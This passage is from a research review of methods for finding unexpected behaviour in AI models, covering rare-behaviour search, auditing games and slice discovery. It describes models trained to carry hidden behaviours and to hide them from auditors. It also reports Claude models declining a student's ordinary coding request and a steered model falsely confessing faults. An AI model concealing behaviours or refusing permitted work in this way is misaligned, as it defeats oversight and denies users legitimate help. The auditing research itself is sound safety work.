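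For the prompt that works once in 1,000 replies, an ideal proposal would produce only replies that show the behaviour, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Each of those replies would be 1,000 times more likely under the proposal, so *R* would always be log(1/1,000), or −6.9. If the investigator found a prompt that worked twice as often, *R* would rise to −6.2, and the investigator could see this improvement without a single success from the original model. A proposal that used wording the original model seldom uses might give an average *R* of −9. The bound would still be correct, but it would show only that the behaviour occurs at a rate of at least 1 in about 8,000 replies.

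Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and found concerning behaviours that nobody had known about. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, and any mistakes in the judge's scores carry over to it.

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) uses a second distribution to write the replies themselves. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the method multiplies the model's usual probability by its probability when a hidden instruction asks for the behaviour, with the second probability raised to a power β. A higher β favours the behaviour more strongly. One of the paper's behaviours is a harmless, real quirk of ChatGPT, in which the model brings up goblins in an unrelated conversation. Suppose a model normally gives "goblin" a probability of 0.1% and "dog" 20%, and the instruction changes these to 50%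 and 1%. With β = 1, the products are 0.0005 and 0.002, so "goblin" goes from 200 times less likely than "dog" to four times less likely. The method normally rules out any token whose usual probability is below a set floor, to keep the replies close to what the model might write unaided.

In a second part of the method, the program that plays the user revises its approach based on the scores of earlier conversations. Skapars and Manino tested eight behaviours in four small models, and the full method beat repeated ordinary sampling in 30 of the 32 combinations. They also checked whether the unmodified models could behave as the steered ones did. In six combinations, ordinary sampling matched the average score of one steered reply after 11 to 898 samples per prompt.

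### How the WeirdChat catalogue came about

WeirdChat is the largest work of this kind so far with public results. Chowdhury and colleagues searched six open models from several developers, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4 31B. They looked only for behaviour that a single prompt can trigger, in five broad categories that include misinformation and models misrepresenting their own actions.

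One kind of search uses the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour. Another uses only the model's replies, so it generates many prompts and tests them all.

A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, then decided whether each reply showed the behaviour, using a rubric of yes/no questions. The first rubrics had gaps. For example, one counted "applying ice to skin" as advice to harm oneself. To fix them, a person labelled conversations that the search had found under a draft rubric. Where the judge disagreed, a language model rewrote the rubric to fit the person's labels. The researchers repeated this until the person and the judge agreed consistently. Labelling the search's own results was important because a random set of conversations would contain few of the odd cases that the search had learned to produce.

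Next, the researchers clustered similar prompts, which gave over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and more than 175,000 annotated conversations. They then generated many new replies for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Using the first replies would overestimate the rate, because a prompt enters the collection only if it has already produced the behaviour, and some prompts do so once by luck.

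Finally, a language model ranked the patterns by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were, giving each an Elo score, a type of rating used in chess. The score doesn't separate surprise from danger, although making up a name for the user is surprising but fairly harmless, and some dangerous replies would surprise nobody who knows the model. The language model also judged what counted as surprising, since the researchers didn't ask people to predict the replies. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models tested, so it may have missed faults that it shares.

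Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why these behaviours occur, including the Russian reply to the lifeboat prompt. They suggest testing which parts of a prompt trigger a behaviour, tracing it to training data, or examining the model's internal workings. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) combines a search with tracing to training data. Its tool SURF looks for unintended responses, such as a model rebutting a statement because of some feature of the prompt, whether or not the statement is true, and a second tool, TURF, looks for the training examples responsible.

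### Searching for behaviours that researchers planted

Nobody knows how many odd behaviours an ordinary model has, so a list of the ones a search found can't show how many it missed. Researchers can measure this by training a model to behave oddly, then having somebody who doesn't know what it was trained to do investigate it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind in which teams of human researchers investigated the model. Each person can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

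Anthropic therefore built agents, language models that choose their own next steps and use tools, to play in their place. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. In one run, the agent guessed from the internal workings that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. Under realistic conditions, the agent won the game in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

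If runs succeed independently, each with a 13% chance, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. Extra runs help only to the extent that the combining agent can recognise a right answer among many wrong ones.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. Anthropic warns that it developed and tested the first agent on the same 2025 game, which may have inflated that agent's results.

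*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, growing peppier as a conversation goes on, or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that show it or with invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess to it, using two methods, one more effective than the other, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

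The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
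| A helper model sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A version of the model pushed towards honesty by changing its internal activity | 22.3% |

The helper accounted for the higher success rates in the middle three rows. When the investigator had the same techniques but had to write the inputs itself, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never used it.

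One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat alone, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the helper had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession.

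Good evidence didn't always lead investigators to the right guess. For the model that grew more enthusiastic, the Petri summaries described the change directly, but investigators mistook it for an attempt to please the user. The model pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, which led them to pursue wrong explanations.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

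These rates are hard to generalise to behaviour that nobody planted. Narrow training may leave clear traces inside a model, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. But the models were also trained to hide their planted behaviours, which could make them harder to find than an accidental quirk such as the Russian reply. The investigator may also have found genuine oddities of Llama 3.3 that counted as wrong guesses.

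### Rubric gaps, unnamed behaviours and frequency

A search for prompts that a judge scores highly will find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one reply out of 10,000, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of normal replies. Even without a search, about 99 of every 100 flagged replies would be false alarms. A search would raise that share, because prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes are much easier to find than prompts that trigger the behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues revised the rubric based on the search's results, which is a good defence but covers only the mistakes already found. Skapars and Manino ran each of their judges on conversations meant to elicit other behaviours. They found little overlap, except that the judge for "reinforcing user delusions" flagged too much, probably because its criteria were too vague.

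Most of these methods also need a description of the behaviour, so they can find ordinary prompts that unexpectedly trigger it, but only for behaviours that somebody has already imagined. Long lists of behaviours help to some extent. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues had a language model extract descriptions of unusual human behaviour from a psychiatric manual, and used them to make 3,804 rubrics. But Skapars and Manino point out that scenarios the searching model can't generate go untested. The auditing agents had no description of the planted behaviour, and their success rates suggest how much harder the search is without one. Comparing two models is another way to search without describing a behaviour.

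A successful search also gives little information about how often ordinary users will meet the behaviour. That overall frequency is the sum of p(behaviour | input) × p(input) over all inputs. It is the normalising constant in Bayes' rule, and the search can find the inputs that are most likely given the behaviour without calculating it. Suppose one prompt triggers a behaviour half the time, but only one message in ten million resembles it. Another prompt triggers a different behaviour 1% of the time, and one message in a hundred resembles it. The second behaviour is 2,000 times more common in use, though the first looks more striking in a catalogue.

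Even on a fixed set of prompts, how easily a search elicits a behaviour is a poor guide to how often it occurs. In Skapars and Manino's tests, two models had almost the same average political bias score under ordinary sampling (28% and 27%), but matching one steered reply took 63 ordinary samples from the first model and 491 from the second.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* treats frequency as a separate problem. The task is to estimate the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution produces an output with some property, even when that probability is too small for ordinary sampling to detect. This matters because, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out, developers may test a model on thousands of examples, but its users will supply far more. Schwettmann says Transluce's searches don't show how likely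 the triggering situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviours on real users' conversations, if the tester has access to them, or building realistic simulated users.

Skapars and Manino argue that examples are more useful to developers than an estimate of frequency, because developers can inspect an example to diagnose its cause and reuse it as training data. This is a fair argument for using search to find reference points, but a developer who has to decide which of 1,300 patterns to fix first also needs to know how often each one occurs.

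## Finding groups of inputs on which a model fails

A developer who finds one failure usually wants to know which other inputs the model will fail on. Testing close variants of the first input is an unreliable way to find them, since Kelly and colleagues found that failure on one prompt only weakly predicts failure on similar prompts. Slice discovery instead starts with a large set of inputs that the model has already processed and whose correct answers are known. A program then searches the set for describable groups with an unusually high error rate.

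### When a group counts as a failing slice

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require two things of a failing slice. It should be as coherent as possible, so that people can interpret it, and it should satisfy

average loss in the slice > average loss over all inputs + ε

The loss measures how badly the model did on an input. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The tester chooses the margin ε.

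Suppose a model gets 5% of 10,000 photographs wrong, and 200 of the photographs form a slice with an error rate of 30%. The slice's error rate is 25 percentage points above the overall rate, so it qualifies whether the required margin is 10 or 20 points. The slice makes up 2% of the photographs but contains 60 of the 500 errors, or 12%. Eliminating all 60 would lower the overall error rate only from 5% to 4.4%. Someone who looked through 50 random errors would see about six from the slice, and might not notice what they have in common.

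Other researchers compare the slice with the inputs outside it. In the example, the model gets 440 of the other 9,800 photographs wrong, or 4.5%, so the difference is 25.5 points instead of 25. The choice of comparison matters more for large slices. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in documents full of linked tables. The model failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others, a difference of 57.5 points. The long-chain questions made up half of the test, so their error rate was about 29 points above the overall error rate.

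A high error rate is too weak a requirement on its own. A program could meet it by putting every failure into one group, as Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. In the example, that group would have 500 members and an error rate of 100%, but the developer would learn nothing new from it.

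If each input comes with recorded properties, a program can search for combinations of properties on which the model has high error. When it tries many combinations, some will show high error by chance. Photographs seldom come with such records, so Gannamaneni and colleagues start from a list of properties that matter for safety, such as a pedestrian's age or how much of the pedestrian is hidden. They use CLIP, a model that can match images with text, to label each photograph with these properties, and then run the same kind of search.

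CLIP's mistakes make slices look better than they are. Suppose it labels 200 photographs as belonging to the slice in the example, but only 140 of them do, and it misses the other 60. The labelled group then has an error rate of about 22% instead of 30%. If a tester has checked a sample of CLIP's labels by hand, the true rate can be recovered:

slice error = [*q* × error in the labelled group − (1 − *p*) × error in the rest] ÷ (*p* + *q* − 1)

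Here *p* is the share of the labelled group that belongs to the slice (0.70), and *q* is the share of the rest that doesn't (0.994). The formula assumes that the model fails equally often on photographs that CLIP labelled correctly and incorrectly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. For instance, both CLIP and the model might make errors on a pedestrian in deep shadow.

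### How Domino finds and names slices

A list of properties can't include one that nobody thought of. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, who may most need a diagnosis. Hospitals may not record whether an X-ray shows a drain, so a program has to find these patients' X-rays from the images alone.

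Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this in three steps.

1. **Embed.** CLIP, or a similar model trained on medical data, turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It places text in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy street lies near the words "snowy street".
2. **Slice.** A mixture model sorts the inputs into clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, together with the frequencies of each true label and each prediction among its members.
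3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. It then picks the phrase, out of thousands, whose embedding best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of cars in snow might just be "car".

The second step chooses the clusters that maximise

sum over inputs of log { sum over clusters of P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × [P(label | cluster) × P(prediction | cluster)]^γ }

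The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with what the input looks like. Suppose a model wrongly detects a bird in a photograph of an empty sky, and the photograph could belong to either of two equally large clusters of skies. Its embedding fits cluster A twice as well as cluster B. In both clusters, 90% of the photographs have the true label "no bird", but the model predicts "bird" for 10% of those in A and 90% of those in B. With γ = 0, only appearance counts, and the photograph belongs to A with a probability of two thirds. With γ = 1, the weights are 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for A and 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for B, so it belongs to B with a probability of 82%. With a very high γ, the method would group inputs almost entirely by type of error.

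To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which they knew the model did badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, and some had many wrong labels. In others, the model could learn a misleading shortcut, like the chest drains. Domino identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. For photographs, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice.

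Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices that the researchers knew were there. On photographs with misleading shortcuts, a simple baseline that sorted the images by true label and prediction did better than the mixture model.

#### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Domino divides all the inputs into clusters. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) searches for one region with high loss at a time, using the embedding from the last layer of the model under test. An input at the centre of the region has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 with distance. The method moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss. It also requires a minimum total weight, so that the region doesn't shrink to the single worst input. To find another region, it reduces the losses in the first and repeats the search.

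One region in a set of Amazon reviews consisted of Spanish reviews, which a model trained on English text consistently rated as negative. By contrast, the individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a four- or five-star review complaining about a wasted purchase.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which reduces the model's embedding to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. It ranks clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. The slice of 200 photographs, with 60 errors, would score 0.30 × 60 = 18 and rank above a cluster of 2,000 with a 6% error rate, which would score 0.06 × 120 = 7.2.

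Plumb and colleagues compared the methods on models they had trained to fail on chosen slices, by mislabelling the training images in those slices. They trained some models to detect squares in simple drawings and others to detect things such as animals in photographs.

| Method | Planted slices found in drawings | Planted slices found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
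| Domino | 64% | 38% |

All three did much worse on photographs, even though the researchers used a more lenient criterion there. Real models probably have many failing slices, and the methods also generally did worse when a model had several, which they tended to merge into one.

How the methods rank depends on the test. When Yu and colleagues ran the same three methods on 886 of the settings built for Domino, Domino did best and PlaneSpot worst.

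### What newer methods change

Papers on most newer methods report precision at 10. The tester takes the ten inputs that best fit a discovered slice and counts how many belong to the known slice.

| Method | Data | Precision at 10 | Best other method in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold compactness (Yu and colleagues) | 886 settings with faces and other photographs | 47% to 61%, by type of slice | 36% to 53% (Domino) |
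| GH-ESD | Objects in about 12,000 photographs | 73% | 63% (HiBug2) |
| CB-SLICE | Birds, faces, pets and handwritten digits | 83% to 100%, by dataset | 50% to 86% |

These scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared between rows.

#### Measuring coherence directly

Clustering makes slices coherent only indirectly. Yu and colleagues measure coherence and maximise it together with the loss. They link each input to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space and define a slice's "manifold compactness" as the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If each photograph has ten links and on average eight of them lead to other members, the compactness is 8. The program gives each input *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

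Σ *w*ᵢ × lossᵢ + λ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

where *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* is one of *i*'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights can't add up to more than a set share of the dataset, and λ sets how much coherence counts.

The method scored highest on compactness in their tests, as expected, since it maximises compactness. Its higher precision is better evidence, because the known slices were defined independently.

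The method needs only a loss for each input, so it also works for tasks other than classification. For a model that detects pedestrians in street scenes, the standard score was 71.4% overall and 53.8% on the slice the method found. All the images the researchers sampled from that slice were taken at night. For a model that recognises blond hair, accuracy on blond people was 76.4% overall and 33.8% on the slice, and the sampled images all showed men.

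#### Asking a person a few questions

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) begins with a few errors that a person has already grouped into a "slice", a set of similar inputs on which the model fails. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. A program might then suggest a second error, in which GPT-5 said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person confirms that the two belong together, and the program uses each such answer to better predict which inputs belong in the slice. It learns fastest when the person checks the inputs it classifies with the least confidence.

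The researchers tested this on online comments, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to represent each comment. For a slice called "disagree", the best program classified 85.8% of comments correctly, using labels for 250 of the 12,504 comments. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the slice's size, because if 80% of the comments lay outside it, a program that classified every comment as outside would be 80% accurate. Slices about an identity, such as "female" or "christian", took only a few hundred labels to detect accurately, probably because the comments in them share vocabulary. People had defined all the slices in advance, so the experiment shows that a few labels can be enough to learn which comments belong to a known slice, but not that the method can find slices nobody knew about.

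#### Starting from hypotheses

Object detectors often fail because of how things in a scene relate to each other, which neither clusters nor lists of tags capture well. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden", for example, don't record that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore works with whole sentences. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, some from general knowledge ("bicycle at night") and some from descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. The program keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

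For example, the method kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which errors showed no consistent trend. Of its 102 slices, 74% matched a slice that experts had defined, and together they covered 90% of the experts' slices. HiBug2, which combines tags, produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the experts' slices.

Most of this success came from the language model's general knowledge. Precision at 10 was 62% with conditions drawn from general knowledge alone, 21% with conditions drawn from the images alone, and 73% with both. If a language model can list a difficulty without looking at the data, an experienced developer could probably have predicted it too.

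#### Tracing errors to named concepts

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that Domino's descriptions come from a separate model, so they may be unrelated to why the tested model failed. Their method uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then choose a label from those concepts alone. The method alters one concept at a time and records how much the output changes. It then clusters the wrong answers by the concepts that affect the output most, and names each cluster after the concepts that most determine which inputs belong to it.

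In one test, a model added two handwritten digits. The method found a cluster in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6, a fault that the researchers hadn't planted. In a cluster from a bird dataset, a model mistook land birds for water birds because it had wrongly judged them to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in that dataset were water birds.

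CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, which need training data labelled with concepts. It also clusters only wrong answers, so a cluster doesn't show how often the model succeeds on similar inputs. For example, the models correctly classified about 80% of the images in one known slice, land birds photographed over water.

*ProbeLLM* and similar tools that cluster a language model's failures leave the same question open. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) moves further away from slices and sorts the mistakes of 83 models by kind, such as leaving out a required detail. These categories describe outputs, which helps a developer see what goes wrong, but a user needs to recognise a risky input before the model answers.

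### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

A list of images becomes useful when someone can describe what they have in common. Plumb and colleagues describe how such a description can mislead. Suppose a model is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A program that looks for errors may return only the 10% the model gets wrong, and a developer who sees that they all show zebras with people may conclude that the model always fails on such photographs.

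Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people reach a correct conclusion in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning and used a model that detects objects in photographs. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the model's errors. Each participant saw 12 of these 60 groups, 20 images at a time, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants wrote down where they thought the model did badly and marked the images that fitted their description.

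The researchers then searched the dataset for images that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions and judged only those 136. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 points lower than its accuracy on images of that object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
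|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot may also help, but the study was too small to show that it does.

The random errors worked fairly well, even though they were unsorted. People can sometimes guess where a model struggles from a handful of mistakes, or perhaps from knowing what makes an object hard to see. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody asked participants to guess before they saw any images.

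More coherent slices were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of images that fitted a description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, about the same as among all descriptions for the two methods (61%). This is consistent with the zebra example, since a set of errors can look coherent even if the model usually succeeds on such images.

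People also described the same slice differently. Three participants saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one of broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could treat the differing descriptions as hypotheses to test. Checking a description on fresh images requires some labelling, but it takes much less work than collecting new training data for a problem that doesn't exist.

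### High error is not the same as surprise

A correctly described failing slice may still be one that everybody expected. When d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a model that guesses people's gender from photographs, the first three regions contained faces seen from the side, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. People also find many of these faces hard to judge, so they would expect the model to have a high error rate on them.

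If people have stated how likely the model is to be right on each input, a tester can look for slices where its accuracy differs from their expectations, using the mean signed gap. This is the expected accuracy on the slice minus the model's accuracy. If nobody has recorded expectations, the tester can instead use the accuracy of people who do the task. In the invented example below, the model's overall error rate is again 5%. A positive difference means the model made more errors than people expected, or than people made on the task.

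| Slice | Model's error | People's own error | Error people expected of the model | Difference from people's own error | Difference from expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred photographs | 30% | 28% | 30% | +2 points | 0 points |
| Clocks with Roman numerals | 15% | 1% | 3% | +14 points | +12 points |
| Crop diseases | 4% | 35% | 30% | −31 points | −26 points |

Ordinary slice discovery would list the blurred photographs first, although the model's errors on them surprise nobody. It would rank the clocks lower and would never report the crop diseases, because the model's error on them is below average. Yet of the three groups, the crop diseases are where the model's performance differs most from what people expect, because it does much better than they expect.

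Real tests include slices of both kinds. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on puzzles in which the solver must find words that meet spelling constraints. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but models found them less than 8% of the time. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong.

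#### Problems with human accuracy as a baseline

The difference between a model's accuracy and people's can mislead if the tester picks the group of inputs by looking at people's mistakes. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compares people with V-JEPA2, a video model, on judgements about how objects move. On clips that fewer than half of the people judged correctly, people's accuracy averaged 30.7% and the model's 50.4%. The model appears to be 20 points better, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. People scored below chance because the clips were selected for their mistakes. Some clips may also have been included only because the people tested happened to misjudge them, so the tester should measure human accuracy again with new people.

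People tend to assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, and likewise for easy ones, so human accuracy is a reasonable first guess at what newcomers expect of a model. It is a worse guess for people who know the model. A Spanish speaker can easily tell whether a Spanish review is favourable, so if human accuracy is the benchmark, the program's results on the Spanish slice look far from what people expect. But someone who knew that the program had learned only from English would have expected it to fail there.

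A simple alternative is to remove hard inputs before the search, as Kelly and colleagues did. People got 90.8% of the remaining seed questions right, and any slice of those questions on which a model fails is at least one where people do well. But this filter also removes every question on which a model might succeed unexpectedly.

#### Searching for surprise directly

None of the methods above takes people's expectations as an input, but some could be adapted. Spotlight and the method of Yu and colleagues need only an embedding and a loss for each input. A tester could replace the loss with the signed gap, which is large only where the model did worse than people expected. To search for unexpected successes instead, the tester could reverse the sign.

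Getting an expectation for each of 10,000 inputs is difficult. A tester could collect a few thousand and train a program to predict the rest, as Vafa and colleagues did with changes in people's beliefs, but the search might then find the program's errors instead of the model's. Asking people only about the slices with the highest error requires fewer answers. With 100 answers per slice, a human error rate of 28% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, precise enough to dismiss the blurred photographs. But a tester who asked only about slices with more than 20% error would miss the clocks.

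## Finding unexpected behaviour by comparing models

Recording what people expect for every input is slow, but running a second model on the same inputs takes only computing time. A tester can then examine the inputs on which the two models behave differently, without needing labelled errors or a description of the unexpected behaviour. The second model can be a competitor's product, an earlier version, or the same model under different test conditions.

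People who upgrade to a new model tend to assume that it will still do what the old one did, so the old model's behaviour is often close to what users expect. Willison (2026) passes on a programmer's report about Pi, a program that lets a model edit files. Newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8, sometimes added invented fields to their edit requests, so Pi rejected the requests even though the edits were usually correct. None of the older models did this. The programmer would have expected such mistakes from a small model, but not from the newest large ones.

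Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives a more general reason for comparing models: people write the standard tests, so those tests cover only risks somebody has already thought of. However, the difference between two models matches the first model's departure from expectations only if the second model does what people expected of the first.

### Images and sentences that divide models

Two accurate image classifiers agree on nearly every ordinary picture, so an ordinary test set reveals little about how they differ. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) built images on which two classifiers disagree, such as one that model A labels as a 7 and model B as a 3. A person may agree with one model or neither, but can't agree with both, so at least one model must be wrong.

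The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise this score:

score = min{ *p*A(7), 1 − *p*A(3), *p*B(3), 1 − *p*B(7) }

Here *p*A(7) is the probability that the image contains a 7, according to model A. Suppose A gives 90% to a 7 and 10% to a 3, while B gives 15% to a 7 and 80% to a 3. The four numbers are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the score is 0.80. If B gave 95% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, the score would drop to 0.05. Because the score is the minimum of the four numbers, it is high only when both models are confident.

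Researchers looking for adversarial inputs usually start from a labelled picture and assume that small changes don't alter what it shows. Golan and colleagues didn't need that assumption, because they had people judge the finished images. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images built for nine classifiers of handwritten digits, and another 60 rated images built for seven object classifiers.

Controversial images made by pairing two standard classifiers usually meant nothing to people, although each model confidently and wrongly detected something in them. Classifiers that had also learned what typical images look like matched people's ratings best overall, but no model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. On ordinary digits, the standard classifiers matched people better than the model that did best overall, so a ranking based on controversial images doesn't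 apply to everyday use.

Few users would submit an image that looks like noise. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, avoided such unrealistic inputs in part of their study by using real sentences from Reddit. They asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. Nine language models predicted the answers about equally well when the sentences were paired at random, but differed greatly on pairs that two models ranked in opposite orders. GPT-2, for example, gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, ranked the sentence about rust higher, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

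### Stress tests for written specifications

Some AI companies publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for faults in these documents. They reasoned that unclear rules produce inconsistent training signals, so models can end up handling hard cases differently.

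The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied subset of 300,000.

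Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each scenario and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to score the real replies. They defined disagreement as

*D* = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value

The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if, for example, six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

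Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's April 2025 specification to find out whether disagreement points to faults in the rules. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each reply complied. "Fail" in the table includes replies whose compliance was unclear.

| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
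| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The share of scenarios in which all five failed rose from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. If five models try different approaches and none complies, the rules themselves may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues read through such cases and found several kinds of problem:

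- **Contradictions.** Models should assume that users have good intentions, but should also withhold dangerous information. When a request might come from a legitimate researcher, any reply can breach one of these rules.
- **Vague terms.** On charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one reply stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both breached the rule to take an objective point of view, but it's unclear what an objective reply would be.
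- **Missing detail.** All five models refused to explain how to build a gun for self-defence. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others simply refused, yet every reply passed.

The judges also often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of replies, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 accepted the reply because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because of the omissions. Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as further evidence of unclear wording, but the disagreements also make the failure rates uncertain. The 9.7% failure rate rose to 49.4% when a reply counted as a failure if any one judge rejected it.

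A model that differs from nearly all the others is also worth examining. For instance, three Claude models declined to just write a short sorting program for a user who needed it for an assignment due the next day, and offered to teach the user instead. That reply might surprise a student but not a teacher.

Because the researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict, the percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations.

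### Comparing the actions of AI agents

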